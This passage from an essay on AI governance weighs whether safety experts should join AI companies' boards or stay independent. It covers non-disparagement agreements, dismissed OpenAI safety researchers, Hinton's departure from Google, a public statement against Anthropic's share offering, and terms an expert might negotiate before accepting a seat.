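The same discussion showed how contracts can limit what an expert says. A reader asked Christiano whether he had signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when he left in 2021. He replied that he had signed the company's standard agreement and had never addressed this publicly, and that he owned no OpenAI shares. The reader found his explanation reasonable. But anyone who had taken a lack of criticism from him as a good sign about OpenAI would have been relying on someone who had promised not to disparage it.

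A critic's post, summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, similarly accuses Anthropic of putting concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backing down only after the public criticised OpenAI for the same practice.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and, the Associated Press reported, accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told the Safety and Security Committee that they had kept to the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

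Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers sent. OpenAI cannot let every employee decide alone which secrets to share. But if an employee's career could end in October over conduct that seemed normal in September, other employees will avoid anything close to it. Christiano had been on the committee for about a month when the letter arrived. He is well placed to press for clearer rules, but the public may never learn whether he did.

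### Leaving to speak freely

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. Later that month he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction, and AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) listed him first among the signatories.

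Geoffrey Hinton didn't need to leave Google to sign the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. His departure mainly gave listeners less reason to wonder whether he was protecting an employer, and let him make more specific demands. In October 2026 he and Yoshua Bengio were among 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Someone whose employer had breaches to report would have found that letter harder to sign.

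Leaving was also easier for Hinton. He was famous and past the usual retirement age, so journalists wanted his opinion whether or not he had a job. A thirty-year-old researcher who resigns may give up valuable shares and get only a day of attention. Bengio offered researchers somewhere else to work. The Canadian and German governments had just promised more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build safe AI. His appeal was therefore partly meant to recruit, though a resignation is more useful if the researcher has somewhere good to go.

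Joe Benton chose an option between joining a company and refusing. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he announced that he was moving to METR, an outside evaluator. He wrote that competition pushed every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. METR's staff can publish criticism and sometimes see a company's internal records. But they need the company to grant them access and its employees to talk to them, so the dismissals at OpenAI matter to outside evaluators too.

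Bengio's argument applies better to such researchers than to directors, because a company needs its researchers to build models but doesn't need a famous director.

### Why the two cases are hard to compare

Christiano estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. If a third of the three-year risk comes from OpenAI, and he reduces that part by one-fiftieth compared with whoever would otherwise have his seat, the total falls from 15% to 14.9%. That is a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe, which would justify years of anyone's work.

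Now suppose his name also makes politicians slightly less willing to restrain the industry, and that this raises the whole risk by one part in a hundred. That adds 0.15 points, so the total becomes 15.05% and he has done more harm than good. Both effects are invented and far too small to measure. An expert who is sure that joining helps, or that it hurts, is probably more confident than the evidence allows.

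The estimates do support one argument for joining early. A risk of 4% in the first year and 15% over three implies about 6% in each of the later years. If a director needs a year to learn how the company works and whom to trust, most of the three-year risk remains when that year ends.

### What public opposition achieves

Eminent people can also use their names against a company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first", and of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

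According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal, and Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who had accused companies of ethics washing. Constantin (2026) noted in *'Not a safe AI company'* that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, had signed alongside safety researchers. Agreement among people with such different aims is better evidence than agreement among friends, who are more likely to be following one another.

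But most of these signatories deserve the same scepticism as a company's endorsers. A Fields medallist has no special knowledge of how Anthropic tests its models, just as George Shultz had none of blood tests. Some also run or have founded technology companies. The charges are more useful than the names because readers can check some of them. The Center accused Anthropic of promoting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, of dropping promises to pause on its own, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anyone can read the prospectus and compare the old and new versions of the safety policy.

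The offering raised about $81 billion, a record, and the shares closed their first day up 17%. It would be easy to conclude that investors ignored the statement and that it failed. The price doesn't show this, for several reasons:

- Nobody knows what the shares would have done without it. If they would have risen by 20%, the missing three points were worth about $45 billion on a company valued at $1.5 trillion.
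- Banks usually gather investors' orders over a week or more before trading starts, so most buyers had probably decided already.
- The first-day rise is measured from a price that the company and its banks chose. The average American offering since 1980 has risen by nearly a fifth on its first day, partly because banks tend to set the price low.
- Anthropic's prospectus had already warned of "political backlash" over its position on safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Investors could have allowed for criticism in the price they offered.
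- Investors buy shares for the profits they expect. Some of them may have welcomed an accusation that the company was racing to be first.

The shares then fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December, according to *Fortune*. The first day's trading therefore does not prove that the statement failed, because by the same reasoning the fall that followed would prove that it worked.

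None of this is evidence that the statement had an effect. Evidence would be researchers citing the statement when they turn down jobs at Anthropic, or legislators citing it when they question the company. These effects would take months to appear, and Anthropic would know about the refusals before anyone else.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* also gave Anthropic nothing specific to do. It asked the public to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power. By contrast, the petitioners at Google wanted one person off a council, and the critics of Axon wanted it to abandon one drone, so each of those companies could see how to end the protest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". People who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up could hardly have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead.

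### What to check before accepting

One of Christiano's readers on LessWrong defended a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and lose their public voice while others stay independent. Another asked why people should have to choose. Whether an expert should join depends largely on terms they can ask about before accepting. Christiano's two seats compare as follows.

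| What to check | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's nonprofit board |
|---|---|---|
| A published charter | Partly; the trust agreement is unpublished | Undertakings to two attorneys general |
| Access to information | Advance notice of certain actions | Observer on the business's board; no published right to documents |
| A right to publish, and to resign with reasons | No published right | No published right |
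| Pay without shares | Yes, trustees hold none | Christiano holds no OpenAI shares |
| A fixed term | One year, renewable by fellow trustees | No term announced |
| Colleagues who would leave together | No known agreement | No known agreement |

The authority of OpenAI's seat is better documented. Under the company's agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general advance notice of any important change to the committee's authority. But a reader on LessWrong pointed out that most of the danger may come from training a model and using it inside the company, before any release. An expert who accepts such a seat should therefore ask to see results during training.

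Companies have good reasons to resist some of these terms, particularly a right to publish. Directors cannot discuss a problem frankly if any of them may describe the meeting in a newspaper. Publishing an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, and a listed company must control who learns its financial results early. DeepMind's reviewers did not learn of some of Alphabet's plans because they had signed no confidentiality agreements. An expert could offer to keep an agreed list of things secret and ask to be free to publish the rest after a fixed delay.

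A right to explain a resignation is easier for a company to grant, since it seldom requires revealing secrets. The company may fear a one-sided account, but it can publish a reply. The right matters because an insider's criticism is harder to dismiss than an outsider's. Kenneth Warner wanted the tobacco industry's own advisers to contradict it, although many other scientists already had. Axon paused work on its drone after nine advisers explained why they were leaving.

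Companies like to pay in shares because it saves cash and gives people a stake in the business's success. That stake is a conflict of interest for an expert who may have to recommend a costly delay. The prospect of a job at the company is another, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management shows, so the expert should also agree to a waiting period before taking one.

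A company will want the power to remove a director who is incompetent or never attends. A single long term, with removal only for stated causes, gives it that power without making the expert seek re-election. It also keeps an expert from staying for decades and growing too comfortable to object.

An agreement to leave together is the most contentious term. Suppose a plan is worth 10 units to a company and each resignation over it would do 3 units of harm. One expert's threat will not stop the plan, but four who have agreed to leave together can do 12 units of harm, more than the plan is worth. Managers may reasonably object that such a group could use the same threat to get its way on small matters. Experts could limit the agreement to one event, such as the company overruling its safety committee. Directors have a legal duty to use their own judgement, so advisers, who don't have that duty,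 can make such a promise more easily.

Experts who refuse should ask similar questions about the alternatives. LawZero has no shareholders, but it depends on governments with their own AI policies. METR can publish findings only about what companies let it see. An independent critic can say anything but may have little new to say.

Before the first meeting, an expert can, without anyone's consent, write down what would make them resign, such as a release against the committee's advice or a refusal to hand over test results, and give the list to a friend outside the company. If the expert's judgement later drifts towards that of their colleagues, the friend can ask why the expert hasn't resigned.
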